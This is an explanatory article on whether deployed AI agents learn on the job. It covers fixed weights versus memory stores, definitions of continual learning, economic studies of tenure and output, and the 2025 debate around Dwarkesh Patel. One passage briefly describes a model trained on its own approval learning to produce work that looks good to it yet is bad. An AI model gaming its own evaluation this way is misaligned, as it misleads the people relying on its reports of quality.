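# Lack of on-the-job learning as a limit on what AI copies are worth as workers

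## What does it mean that a deployed AI model does not learn on the job?

On-the-job learning is the lasting improvement that workers get from doing their work. Large language models (LLMs), the AI behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, mostly lack it. Suppose a bank gives the same customer-service job, for six months, to a new employee and to an AI agent, which is an LLM in software that lets it use tools and carry out multi-step tasks. By the end, the employee knows which forms the compliance team tends to send back and how the branch manager wants a difficult case written up, and much of this has become habit. The agent may have handled far more requests, but unless the bank has switched to a newer version, the numbers that make up its model are the same as on the first morning. The only records of its six months are outside the model, in the finished cases in the bank's systems and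 any notes the software saved. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) write in *Learning on the Job* that in many organisations an agent ends its service no more capable than it began. Their company builds a memory system for agents, so they have an interest in making this claim, but it is uncontroversial that the model itself stays the same.

This difference matters for arguments about how much AI could do, and how much power it could gain, that start by counting workers. A model's owner can run many instances (or copies) of it at once, each a separate running session, and some of these arguments count each instance as one worker. If much of a worker's value comes from experience in the job, a million instances that never build up that experience may be worth much less than a million employees. The count could also be too low if instances can save what they learn and share it.

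### Training, deployment and the text in between

An LLM consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed recipe for computing with them. The weights start out random. During training, a program repeatedly feeds the model text, measures how far the output is from the target, and adjusts the weights slightly to narrow the gap. Once the developer deploys the finished model, making it available to users, the weights normally stay fixed. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from January 2026, gives the example of a user who tells a model in a chat that it did a good job, which has no effect on the weights. Most developers would not want praise to change them, because malicious users could easily corrupt a model that changed with every piece of feedback. A developer can still change the weights later by fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further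 on new material, but this is a separate process that in effect produces a new version.

Anything that differs between sessions therefore has to reach the model as input, mostly text. Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the context window is the amount of text a model can read at once. By early 2026, several models had windows of one to two million tokens. Two million tokens is about 25 novels, according to Transformer. A model can learn a lot from the text in its window. Given a few invoices labeled with the right accounting codes, it will often assign the right code to the next one, with no change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it lasts only as long as the examples stay in the window.

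The harness, the software around the model, controls what goes into the context window. It passes on the user's request, runs the tools and returns their results. When a session grows too long, many harnesses replace the earlier part with a shorter summary so that work can continue, which is called compaction. A harness may also keep a memory store of notes, rules or records in files or a database outside the model, and can copy entries from it into the window of a later session. Transformer likens this to Leonard in the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. The comparison describes the mechanism fairly, but it doesn't show how much good notes can do.

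### A formula for what changes

*Continual Learning Exam*, a set of professional tasks for testing agents, comes with a formula that covers all of these arrangements. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) numbers each round of learning; without the numbering the formula is

(θ′, s′) = U(θ, s, e)

Here θ is the model's weights, and s is the state the system keeps outside them, such as memories and written procedures. The experience e records what the agent did, what happened in response, and any feedback. The update rule U is whatever process turns that experience into changes, and primes mark the values after the update.

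In the simplest case, U returns θ and s unchanged, so the system keeps nothing from the task. This happens when a programmer sends separate requests to a model with no memory store. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) call such a system stateless in *Continual Learning Bench*. Its response depends only on the current task, so it cannot improve from one task to the next. It may still do excellent work, and letting it reason for longer or check its own answers can improve each answer, but it starts the next task in the same state unless something saves the result.

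In other systems, s changes but θ does not. Tablan and colleagues built one for a simulated bank. After each conversation with a customer (played by another LLM), the agent found out whether it had succeeded and wrote down one rule of the form "when this happens, do that". The rule went into a store that the agent could search in later conversations, while the model's weights stayed the same.

Finally, U may change θ itself. What the model learns this way takes up no room in the window and can affect everything the model does. This broad effect is useful but also risky, because training on new material can damage older abilities (catastrophic forgetting). Tablan and colleagues add that every change to the weights requires a new round of evaluation and safety checks.

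The boundary between the first two cases depends on the period considered. During a session, the text in the context window is part of s, so an agent that works in one unbroken session for a week carries its experience forward for that week. If the harness then discards the text, the agent has retained nothing from that session when assessed over six months. *Continual Learning Exam* counts a record in a business application as part of the agent's environment, and counts a summary as part of s only if the harness brings it into the model's context. The bank agent's closed cases are therefore part of the environment, and the agent can use them as experience only if a later session looks them up.

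Agent products in late 2026 are usually the middle case, with fixed weights and a changing store. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run persistently, concludes that they adapt mostly through retrieval and stored state and seldom through further training. *Continual Learning Exam* tested 17 combinations of harness and model, all with fixed weights, and only harness state carried over from task to task. Weights do change when a developer releases a new model, but every customer gets the same update, and it would not normally contain the habits of one bank branch.

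### How far "models reset each session" is still true

The common shorthand that models reset each session is accurate for the weights and the context window, but less and less accurate for whole products. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, each session begins with a fresh context window, but Claude Code then loads a file of instructions written by the user and a set of notes that Claude has written from the user's corrections and preferences. The documentation also warns that Claude treats both as context rather than binding instructions, so the agent can fail to apply a lesson even when the notes containing it are in the context window.

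ChatGPT has moved further from the shorthand that a deployed model does not learn. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026), it first got a memory in April 2024, which recorded little beyond what users explicitly asked it to remember. In April 2025 the company added a background process that goes through past chats and writes notes from them. The 2026 version also revises the notes as time passes, so an entry about an upcoming trip to Singapore becomes one about a past trip. The process is selective, and OpenAI says on its help page that what ChatGPT draws from old chats can change as the system updates what is most useful to remember.

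OpenAI took a more cautious approach with its coding agent, Codex. OpenAI's *Memories*, the Codex documentation as of May 2026, describes local files that summarise earlier work. The feature was off by default and, at launch, unavailable in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. It skipped short sessions, and the documentation advised teams to keep any rule that must always apply in their written guidance. Whether an agent starts from zero therefore depends partly on a setting, so two instances of the same model can differ.

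### Facts, skills, preferences and speed

People tend to use "learning" to mean several different abilities, and an agent can have one without the others. For example, OpenAI judges ChatGPT's memory by whether it carries useful context forward, follows the user's preferences and stays current. None of these criteria tests whether ChatGPT gets better at a kind of work.

Remembering facts is the least demanding kind of on-the-job learning. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks what to buy for underwater flash photography. Without memory, the model gives a general shopping list, but with memory it names a part that fits the camera and housing the user has mentioned before. Learning preferences is similar but harder, because the agent has to apply them unprompted, as when a vegetarian asks for meal ideas without repeating the restriction. At work, preferences belong to a firm or a client as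 often as to one person, and many of them have never been written down.

Improving at a skill takes more than remembering facts, as a task from *Continual Learning Bench* shows. An agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews, with up to 15 exploratory queries for each, and scores higher the fewer it uses. The designers disguised the column names and stored prices in whole cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. An agent that works this out early should need far fewer queries later. Halfway through, the database changes, and part of what the agent has learned becomes wrong. An agent could have every earlier result in its notes and still do badly, because it fails to see which ones apply to the current question or trusts one that is out of date. For this reason Asawa and colleagues, like Tablan and colleagues, regard the standard memory tests as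 insufficient. Those tests measure whether a system can recall a fact from an earlier conversation, but not whether its later work improves.

Sample efficiency is how fast a learner improves, measured per example or attempt. In the formula, it is how much better the system becomes for a given amount of e. Employees often need only one correction. LLMs can also learn from a handful of examples in context, but the lesson is lost once the text is gone. Training the weights makes a lesson last, but it usually takes many more examples. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight ways of updating a model, and in one of its experiments the training set for each new task had 500 examples. LLMs therefore have difficulty learning quickly and keeping the result, so it is misleading to call them slow learners without that qualification.

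These abilities need not all have the same remedy. *RADE* (2026), a proposal for running LLM systems safely, points out that the demands grouped under "continual learning" arise on different timescales. It argues that recent facts, user preferences and knowledge specific to an organisation can be stored outside the model, while the weights should change less often and only in response to patterns that have proved stable.

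### Competing definitions of continual learning

Deployed models are said to lack what researchers call continual learning, but whether they do depends on the definition. The oldest definition comes from work on neural networks and concerns forgetting. It says that a network that has learned task A should be able to learn task B without losing A. Not forgetting is a poor measure of a worker's worth on its own, because a model whose weights never change forgets nothing. Researchers have therefore also asked for plasticity, the continued ability to learn new things.

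Another approach comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines the problem as one in which the best agents never stop learning. A job at a bank whose products and rules keep changing probably fits this definition, whether a person or an AI does it. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* focuses on an agent that accumulates knowledge and develops increasingly sophisticated skills over a long lifetime.

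Researchers' 2026 definitions of continual learning for LLMs are mostly about performance. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* defines it as increasing competence as the world changes, whether the agent meets a new domain or the facts relevant to a familiar task change. The update may go into the context, the weights or a memory. Asawa and colleagues define continual learning as improvement through sequential experience and measure it by "gain", a system's score when it keeps its experience minus its score when it starts each task fresh. The subtraction matters because a strong model can score well on every task while learning nothing from any of them.

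Sources disagree about which mechanism counts as learning. Transformer defines learning as essentially a model updating its weights, and by that definition an agent that only keeps notes has not learned anything. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) instead treats the memory as the place where learning happens, with the base model unchanged. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) likewise applies the term to an agent that revises its written skills while the model stays frozen. Many products on sale have begun to learn on the job if changes to memory count, but almost none do if learning requires updating the weights.

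For judging AI systems as workers, the most useful definition of continual learning is lasting improvement from experience after deployment, without the loss of useful earlier abilities. An employer has little reason to care where the lesson is stored, but has reason to care whether the agent works better in its sixth month than in its first and can still do what it could do before. According to *RADE*, a system that updates often but loses track of what it used to do "is not learning in the operational sense; it is ...". Storing more lessons is not enough to meet this definition either, because the store can grow every day while the work stays the same or gets worse.

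## How much of a human worker's value comes from time in the job?

Economists have two ways to measure how much people improve at a job. Most studies use wages, which payrolls and surveys record for millions of workers, and treat rising pay as a sign of rising productivity. Fewer studies measure what workers produce. In the wage studies, estimates of how much ten years with one employer adds to a worker's pay range from almost nothing to more than a quarter. The output studies find large early gains in some jobs, but they suggest that part of the knowledge behind those gains is held in the workplace rather than by the worker.

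### General and firm-specific skill

In *Human Capital* (1964), the economist Gary Becker distinguished general skills, which raise a worker's output at many employers, from firm-specific skills, which raise it only at the current one. For a bank employee, understanding double-entry bookkeeping is a general skill, while knowing which forms the compliance team tends to send back is firm-specific. Many skills fall in between because they are useful throughout an industry or occupation.

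An AI model can get much of its general skill from training, before it starts any job, but little of the skill specific to one firm. If human workers become more valuable mainly through general experience, the lack of on-the-job learning might reduce a well-trained model's value only slightly. The reduction would be larger if workers gain mainly from time with one employer.

In *Labor Mobility and Wages*, Mincer and Jovanovic (1979) attributed roughly half of the wage growth over a working life to general experience, a quarter to experience in a particular firm, and a quarter to moves between firms. Economists have argued about the firm-specific quarter ever since.

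### The wage return to tenure

In American survey data from 1968 to 1981, workers with ten years of tenure, meaning time with their current employer, earned about 30% more than workers with the same total work experience who had just started their jobs. Altonji and Shakotko (1985), in *Do Wages Rise With Job Seniority?*, argued that most of this difference has nothing to do with learning. People tend to keep well-paid jobs that suit them, so workers with long tenure would earn more even if nobody improved. Altonji and Shakotko removed this effect by using only changes in tenure within a single job. Their preferred estimate was that ten years of tenure raises wages by 6.6%.

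Topel's *Specific Capital, Mobility, and Wages* (1990) used two more years of the same survey and reached a very different answer. Topel first measured how fast wages grow within a job, which mixes the effect of tenure with that of general experience. He then estimated the effect of general experience from the wages of people starting new jobs, and subtracted it. He estimated that ten years of tenure raise the typical American man's wage by over 25%, which he regarded as a lower bound, and that such a worker would lose the same amount if his job ended involuntarily.

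The two results use data on nearly the same workers, so the gap between them is due mostly to method. Altonji and Williams (2005) reassessed both in *Do Wages Rise with Job Seniority?* and estimated that ten years of seniority raises wages by 0.11 log points, or roughly 12%. They thought this was probably still too high because of the wage measure that all three studies used.

Some of the remaining return may not be specific to the firm. When *Industry-Specific Capital and the Wage Profile* accounts for a worker's total experience in the industry, the return to time with one employer almost disappears, though the result varies by occupation. *Returns to Tenure* (Theodoropoulos and Singleton, 2026) describes a 1995 study by the economist Derek Neal that also supports this. Workers who lost their jobs and found new ones in the same industry kept a large part of the premium from their old job,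 while those who changed industry lost much more.

Among the 47 studies that Theodoropoulos and Singleton reviewed, American estimates of the wage return to ten years of tenure range from about −8% to about 50%. They then applied several of the standard methods to one set of British payroll records, covering about 154,000 worker-firm pairs. Five years of tenure went with wages about 11% higher in the simple comparison, about 5% higher by Altonji and Shakotko's method, and only about 1% higher when they tracked wage changes within each pair. They conclude, plausibly, that there is no single return to tenure.

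Even if wages rose little with time in a job, that would not show that workers learn little. Pay may not track skill, because employers may hold it back in the early years and raise it later to keep staff, or follow a fixed pay scale. Wages are an especially poor guide to firm-specific skill, because no other employer will pay for it. A firm can therefore keep much of the benefit when an employee learns how its systems work.

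### What workers produce

The effect of time in the job is unusually easy to measure for windshield installers, because each works mostly alone and the output is easy to count. Shaw and Lazear (2007), in *Tenure and Output*, followed 1,225 new installers at the American company Safelite for up to 19 months. After one year, output was 53% higher than at the start. Among installers on hourly pay, output rose by 62% but wages did not rise at all, so their wages were a poor measure of how much they had learned.

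Shaw and Lazear compared each installer's output with that same installer's earlier output, which matters because weaker installers tended to leave. Averaging all installers at each level of tenure made the early rise more than 50% steeper. Their method does not separate skill from effort. Safelite was moving its staff from hourly pay to pay per windshield at the time, and installers who switched produced about 18% more, which suggests that some had not been working as hard as they could. New workers on hourly pay may also have worked harder as they saw what longer-serving colleagues earned. Shaw and Lazear also could not tell how much of the skill would have been useful at another glass company.

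Few jobs have output as easy to count as windshields, so for *How Worker Productivity and Wages Grow with Tenure and Experience*, Caplin, Lee and colleagues (2022) asked managers at Danish firms about the most common job in their firm. The managers estimated how long someone with no relevant experience would keep getting meaningfully better at that job. About half said one year was enough to stop improving, about 40% said it took at least three years, and 10% said at least five. Caplin and colleagues combined these answers with the wages managers would offer, and estimated that productivity rises with tenure two to three times as much as pay does. These results depend on managers' impressions, and the most common job in a firm is often an entry-level one, so senior jobs may take longer to learn.

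The managers also estimated how much experience elsewhere would shorten the time needed to learn a job. In jobs that take many years to learn, one or two years of relevant experience shortened that time by about one or two years, and further years helped less. In jobs that people learn quickly, outside experience was a poor substitute for time in the firm, perhaps because a newcomer to a simple job mostly has to learn how that particular firm does it.

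The range is wider still outside ordinary jobs. Jovanovic (1995) reports gains from experience of anywhere from a few percentage points in some individual tasks to a tenfold increase when groups assemble airframes. He cautions that firms also spend heavily on training and extra engineers when a new process begins, so some of the apparent learning by doing comes from that spending. These gains vary too much for a single number to describe what experience adds to a worker, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's claim that context matters more than raw intelligence probably holds for some jobs but not others.

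### A learning curve for customer support

A simple formula describes the pattern that many of these studies find, in which people improve quickly at first and then more slowly:

p(t) = P − (P − p0)·exp(−t/τ)

Here t is the time in the job and p(t) is the worker's output at that time. Output starts at p0 and approaches a plateau, P. The last term is the gap that remains between the worker's output and the plateau. After a time τ, the worker has closed about 63% of the initial gap. The formula leaves out forgetting and assumes that the job stays the same.

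In customer support, the effect of experience on output has been measured. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by chat for a large American software company. Customers were small businesses, and a typical session took about 40 minutes, mostly spent working out what was wrong. The main measure was problems resolved per hour. Brynjolfsson and Li (2024), in *The Economics of Generative AI*, describe a chart of the results by tenure in which new agents resolve about 1.75 problems an hour. Those who work without AI assistance reach about 2.6 by their tenth month, an increase of roughly half.

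Two points on a curve cannot determine both the plateau P and τ, so one has to be guessed. If the agents have almost stopped improving by month ten, P might be 2.7, which gives a τ of about 4.4 months. If they still have room to improve and P is 3.0, τ is about 8.8 months. The speed of learning is therefore quite uncertain, but other results change less. Across the two cases, a new agent starts at 58% to 65% of the plateau, and average output over the first year is 2.3 to 2.4 problems an hour, about a third above the starting rate. A similar ratio could be used to discount a count of AI copies that never improve beyond their first day, although a copy may not start at the same level as a person.

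The fit probably overstates how much each person learned. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite industry estimates that 60% of contact-centre agents leave each year. If the weaker agents leave sooner, as the weaker windshield installers did, average performance rises with tenure even when nobody improves. With turnover this high, an employer's whole team is rarely on the plateau. When an experienced agent quits, the replacement starts near p0, so a human workforce also loses part of what it has learned.

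### Skill that does not travel between hospitals

Data on heart surgeons in Pennsylvania can be used to test for firm-specific skill without relying on people changing jobs. Many of these surgeons work as contractors at more than one hospital, so researchers can compare the same surgeon's results at different hospitals within the same few months. Huckman and Pisano (2003), in *The Effect of Organizational Context on Individual Performance*, examined over 38,000 coronary bypass operations that 203 surgeons performed at 43 hospitals in 1994 and 1995. They related each patient's risk of dying in hospital to the number of bypasses the surgeon had performed in the previous quarter, counting those at the same hospital separately from those elsewhere, and adjusted for how ill the patient was.

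Surgeons who had recently operated more at a hospital had better results there. An increase of one standard deviation in a surgeon's recent operations at a hospital was associated with a 0.34 percentage point lower risk of death there, a drop of about 19% relative to the average predicted risk. The same increase at other hospitals was associated with a difference of 0.01 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. In one extreme case, 0.7% of a surgeon's patients died at the main hospital and 6.8% at a second one. The second hospital's patients were sicker, but after adjusting for that, the surgeon's death rate there was still five times as high.

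Familiarity with the team is a plausible reason why a surgeon's volume at a hospital would matter more there than volume elsewhere. The nurses, anaesthesiologists and technicians usually work for one hospital, and a practised surgical team can often operate with very little talking. But a surgeon who brings a hospital many patients may be able to demand its best staff. Huckman and Pisano used the surgeon's share of the hospital's bypasses as a measure of this influence. When they added it to their analysis, the surgeon's volume there still mattered, but the evidence that it mattered more than volume elsewhere became much weaker.

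The study measures recent practice over a single quarter, not experience built up over years, though it is often read as evidence of learning. Huckman and Pisano acknowledge that they cannot separate surgeons who learned to work with a team from those who suited it from the first day. They estimate a moderate effect, in which moving all operations by a typical multi-hospital surgeon to the surgeon's main hospital would cut the death rate by 3% to 11%, depending on how evenly the surgeon had divided the work. Performance therefore depends partly on the hospital, even in a profession with long and standardised training, but the study does not establish how much of that dependence comes from experience.

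### Knowledge held in procedures and records

An organisation can instead improve while its workers retain little of what was learned. Levitt, List and Syverson (2013), in *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, studied detailed data from a major carmaker's assembly plant. They found that much of the plant's learning came about through its workers, but that the workers did not retain most of it. They consider this consistent with the plant's systems for measuring and improving productivity. Suppose a worker notices that a door seal keeps slipping and an engineer changes how the line fits it. Everyone who later takes over that station benefits, even if they never saw the fault.

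In such a plant, each worker's defect rate could fall with tenure because the line was improving, which would look like personal learning. A newcomer would then start at the plant's current defect rate rather than where the first workers began. Outside factories, this applies to the extent that organisations write down what their people discover or build it into their processes. A surgeon's knowledge of how a particular nurse works, for example, may not fit into any procedure.

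The support agents fall between these cases, because their employer kept records of their work but had not turned them into instructions. During the period Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied, the company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies to the agents and linked to internal technical documents. Its developer had fine-tuned GPT-3, an early LLM, on past chats labeled by outcome, giving extra weight to chats by the best agents. Many of the habits that made these agents effective, such as knowing when to ask a clarifying question, are hard to state as rules, but the chats contained examples of them.

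The assistant raised the number of problems agents resolved per hour by 15% on average, and by 30% among less skilled and less experienced agents. Agents with two months of tenure who used it performed as well as agents with more than six months who did not, so suggestions drawn from other people's work could replace at least four months of experience. The most experienced agents gained little speed, and the quality of their chats fell slightly, as one would expect if the assistant mostly passed on what they already knew.

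New agents also kept some of what the assistant showed them. When technical faults took it offline, agents who had been using it still did better than they had before they got it, and those who had followed its suggestions closely improved the most. The records therefore helped people learn faster as well as do the immediate task. But the assistant offered no suggestion when it had too few chats on a topic to draw on.

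The assistant seems to have made agents more productive as well as helping them learn faster. According to Brynjolfsson and Li, agents who had it from their first day resolved about 3.4 problems an hour by month five, well above what unassisted agents reached by month ten. In the formula, that would mean a higher P as well as a shorter τ. Part of the difference may arise because the agents who eventually got the assistant were already somewhat more productive before they had it. The 15% estimate corrects for this by comparing the same agents with and without the assistant.

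Other companies may not get the same result. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, found that AI help improved interactions with customers but not how well their problems were resolved. The AI help also disrupted top performers' work.

### What output measures leave out

As the Alibaba result illustrates, any output measure can miss some of a worker's improvement. A count of windshields per day leaves out how well the glass was fitted, and a count of hospital deaths leaves out how well the surviving patients recovered. In the American support study, the share of problems resolved and the customers' ratings barely changed on average, so nearly all of the measured gain was in speed.

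Researchers also have to choose jobs in which one person's output is easy to separate from everyone else's. Shaw and Lazear point out that such jobs are simple, and that people probably learn complex jobs more slowly and keep learning for longer. They think their own figure underestimates what skill development is worth across occupations. No comparable curve exists for experienced lawyers or managers, whose judgement may matter most in a few unusual cases a year.

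Measures of individual output also leave out what experienced workers do for other people. The top support agents gained almost nothing from the AI assistant by the company's main measure, yet their past chats were given the most weight in training it. When a novice used one of its suggestions to solve a problem faster, the company counted the gain as the novice's. The best agents were also following the suggestions more and more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues worry that if these agents stop working out their own solutions, later versions of the assistant will have less to learn from when new problems appear.

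## Why did some call this the main bottleneck in 2025, and what did critics answer?

In his June 2025 essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, published on the Dwarkesh Podcast website, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that companies were getting so little humanlike work out of LLMs mainly because the models do not improve with practice. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can.) Several well-known researchers reached similar conclusions that autumn, mostly for other reasons, while critics disputed nearly every step of the argument. Patel has since changed his mind about how soon AI will overcome the problem, but he still thinks it limits today's AI workers.

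### Patel's argument

Patel had spent probably over a hundred hours building small LLM tools for his podcast. They rewrote automatic transcripts, picked out clips to post and helped him draft essays. He rated the models five out of ten at this work, even though the tasks were short, self-contained and text-only. His bigger complaint was that the models didn't improve, whereas his human editors had become very good by noticing small things about what he and the audience liked. He still paid a person to rewrite transcripts, although an LLM could technically do it.

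The argument has four premises and two conclusions:

1. People are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and make small improvements as they practise. Raw intelligence matters less.
2. LLMs do not improve this way. A user can keep adjusting the prompt, but otherwise has to accept the abilities the model came with.
3. Notes and summaries passed between sessions cannot make up the difference, except perhaps in fields like software where most of the work is text.
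4. Extra training cannot make it up either, because it needs a custom set-up for each small part of a job.
5. So without progress in continual learning, AI will do many separate tasks tolerably well but will not be able to work as an employee.
6. There is no obvious way to add such learning to current models, so it will probably take years.

Patel was replying to Anthropic researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken. They had said on his podcast that even if AI progress stalled, companies could collect enough data on white-collar tasks to automate them within five years. Patel thought less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear in that case. He gave no calculation for this figure, so it is best read as a rough judgement.

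He also said he would take an even bet on 2028 for an AI that could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing invoices by email, and on 2032 for an AI that learns on the job as easily and quickly as a person in any white-collar work. His test for the second was an AI video editor that, after six months, understands his preferences, channel and audience as well as a human editor would.

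The evidence on human workers only moderately supports the first premise, because the gains from experience vary so much between jobs. Experience probably makes up less of a worker's value in jobs people learn within a year than it does for Patel's editors.

### Can written notes carry a skill?

Patel's best-known example concerns the third premise. A student tries to play the saxophone, and as soon as she makes a mistake, the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next student, who has also never played, reads the notes and tries. Patel thinks the notes could never be good enough for a later student to play well on the first attempt, however much the teacher polished them. LLM users are in the teacher's position because each session starts with a new student.

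Patel had also seen models lose useful things they had learned in a session. When he drafted an essay with an LLM, its first few paragraphs were bad. After he rewrote them and told the model why, its suggestions became good, but the next session started from nothing. After compaction, Claude Code would often undo an optimisation that he and the agent had worked hard to find, because the summary left out the reason for it.

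Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, replied that Patel was underrating what notes can do. A harness can give the model hundreds of thousands of tokens, let it search many more, and have it write programs or call other instances with different instructions. The user can also restart the model from the same state as often as necessary, which a music teacher can't do with a student. Mowshowitz was confident that with enough work he could write a program that made a robot play the saxophone almost perfectly. That program would store the skill as text, though as code rather than advice.

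Mowshowitz suggested simpler remedies for the other two problems. Patel could give the model a selection of his past rewrites at the start of each session, and the agent could explain each optimisation in a comment beside the code. Mowshowitz did not know whether the comments would work yet. That October, he wrote in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* that missing context and trouble with particular tasks were holding AI back more than a lack of intelligence, especially outside coding. He thought people could fix much of this quickly with effort.

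Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, objected to the comparison with people. In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, he argued that continual learning as Patel describes it does not matter for AI's current path of progress. In a line quoted in *do we need models to be continuous learners?*, he compared the field to aviation, where engineers are no longer trying to build a bird and want to get from the Wright brothers' aeroplane to the 737 as fast as possible. On this view, larger contexts and better systems around the model could make AI very useful without humanlike learning. Lambert expected someone to solve continual learning eventually, but he thought the result would be a new type of AI.

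The saxophone example is misleading for much office work. Playing the saxophone depends on breath and finger control that nobody can fully put into words, but a bank employee can write down how the branch manager wants a difficult case presented. The example fits better where experts can't explain what they know, as with the support agents who knew when to ask a clarifying question. The AI assistant that passed on some of their habits was fine-tuned on their chats, which is closer to Patel's idea of accumulating experience in the brain than to leaving notes for the next student.

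### Can developers train the missing skills in?

If notes are not enough, a developer could train the model on the job's tasks. The usual method is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task many times and training reinforces the behavior that scored well. RL needs an "environment", a practice version of the task with a way to score the result. Patel pointed out that his editors had become good without anyone building an environment for each part of their work.

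Six months later, Patel (2025) applied the same point to the whole industry in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. AI companies were paying suppliers to build environments that taught models to use a web browser or make a financial model in Excel. He argued that this spending made little sense if models would soon learn such skills on the job as humans do, and that if they would not, AGI was not imminent.

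Patel took an example from a dinner conversation. A biologist said that part of her work was to look at slides and decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher answered that image classification was a textbook problem and that it would be easy to train a model for it. Patel agreed that this was possible, but thought it missed what makes human workers valuable. A person makes a hundred judgements in a day, and he thought it would not be worth building a separate training pipeline for each small task, such as reading slides prepared the way one laboratory prepares them.

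His either-or is too strict, because a company might train a common skill in advance even if its model could learn on the job. Teaching the skill once is cheaper than having every copy learn it again for every customer. Patel raised this objection himself and accepted it for tools like browsers, but he thought people underrate how much of most jobs is specific to one company. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how large that share is, which labour economists have not settled for human workers either. Other critics noted that developers can specialise a model in stages, for example by fine-tuning it for legal work and then for something narrower, which would reduce what it has to learn on the job, though some would remain.

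Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied in a comment under the June essay, which he had first posted on Twitter. He agreed that learning on the job is very useful, but he disputed Patel's claim that RL differs in kind from human learning. In his view, people at work mostly notice that something went well or badly, sometimes because a colleague tells them, and then adjust. A model could do the same with RL. It would currently do it worse for two reasons:

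- It is less reliable at judging its own work. Training a model to earn its own approval can teach it to produce work that looks good to it and is still bad.
- It has lower sample efficiency, which matters most when feedback is rare.

Greenblatt thought both were differences of degree and said AI was improving at both. He also thought fine-tuning with a little RL would probably solve Patel's podcast tasks, but that no company offered this as an easy-to-use feature.

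Even if AIs differ from people only in how many examples they need to learn something, that difference can decide whether an AI is worth employing. A branch manager will correct a new employee a few times, but not 10,000 times. Some critics thought data efficiency was a more important problem than continual learning, and Patel moved towards this view in June 2026, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*. He estimated that a person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in some 200 million tokens by adulthood, while the most advanced models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. Patel called this close to a million-fold difference, though his figures give a ratio anywhere from about 50,000 to several million.

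Making models larger would not close a gap of this size, according to the standard scaling law, a formula fitted to the results of many training runs:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's error at predicting text, N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the error that would remain with unlimited weights and data. The 2022 paper that introduced the Chinchilla model estimated α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. When a developer splits a computing budget optimally between size and data, the size term, A/N^α, equals β/α, or about 0.82, times the data term. An infinitely large model would have no size term, so its data term could be 1.82 times as large for the same total error. The developer could therefore cut the data by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5. Patel rounds this to ten, compares it with a human advantage of thousands to millions, and concludes that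 people are on a different curve.

The calculation holds only for the training methods behind the formula, so it does not rule out a better method. It also compares a child's whole upbringing with a model's whole training, while an employer cares about how fast an already trained model learns one more job. On that, Patel cites the market for expert data, where developers still pay hundreds of specialists or more to produce examples for each skill, whereas an educated person does not need a hundred teachers to learn another programming language.

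### Is learning what holds AI workers back?

Greenblatt thought that on most useful tasks, something other than poor on-the-job learning stopped models first. He wrote that models could not match people who had three hours to work on autonomous software engineering, usually because the models were bad at acting as agents or got confused. A worker who fails within three hours would gain little from six months of experience. Greenblatt still agreed with Patel that massive white-collar automation was unlikely without further AI progress.

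His software evidence is from June 2025, and models have become much better at long tasks since then. Even if his objection was right at the time, it is weaker now, because a lack of experience matters more once a model can do the rest of the job. However, software may not be typical. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has used coding to argue that models can do a great deal without learning on the job.

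Mowshowitz disputed the 25% figure on different grounds. He thought that even if LLMs never improved beyond their 2025 level, they would transform the economy, because companies would rearrange work around what the models could do. He also considered the comparison with employees unfair, because employers and schools spend years training people before they become productive. An American doctor, for example, needs college, medical school and a long residency. A hundred hours of building tools is tiny by comparison. He added that Patel is exceptionally good at an unusual job, while most hours of white-collar work depend less on personal style. This is a fair reason to doubt that a podcast is representative, but it weakens the employment estimate more than the claim that AI could not take over whole jobs.

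In December 2025, Patel argued against blaming slow adoption for AI's limited effect on companies. He noted that skilled immigrants join the economy right away, and argued that an AI with the abilities of a human worker should be even easier to take on, because it could read a company's messages and files in minutes and the employer would know what it was getting. If such an AI existed, he argued, companies would spend trillions of dollars a year on AI, but in late 2025 they were spending far less. His argument assumes that companies can integrate an AI agent as easily as a person. They have long experience recruiting and supervising people but very little managing agents, so slow adoption could explain part of the shortfall even if missing abilities explain most of it.

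### Karpathy, Sutskever and Sutton

The researchers who seemed to side with Patel in autumn 2025 did not share his diagnosis. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI work at Tesla, told Patel in October that AGI was still a decade away. He was thinking of agents that a company could use like an employee or an intern. He said they lacked several abilities, including continual learning and handling images and other kinds of input well. Working on self-driving cars at Tesla had also taught him how long it takes to turn an impressive demonstration into a dependable product. He based his estimate on intuition from about 15 years in the field, and Mowshowitz thought a decade was far too long for useful agents.

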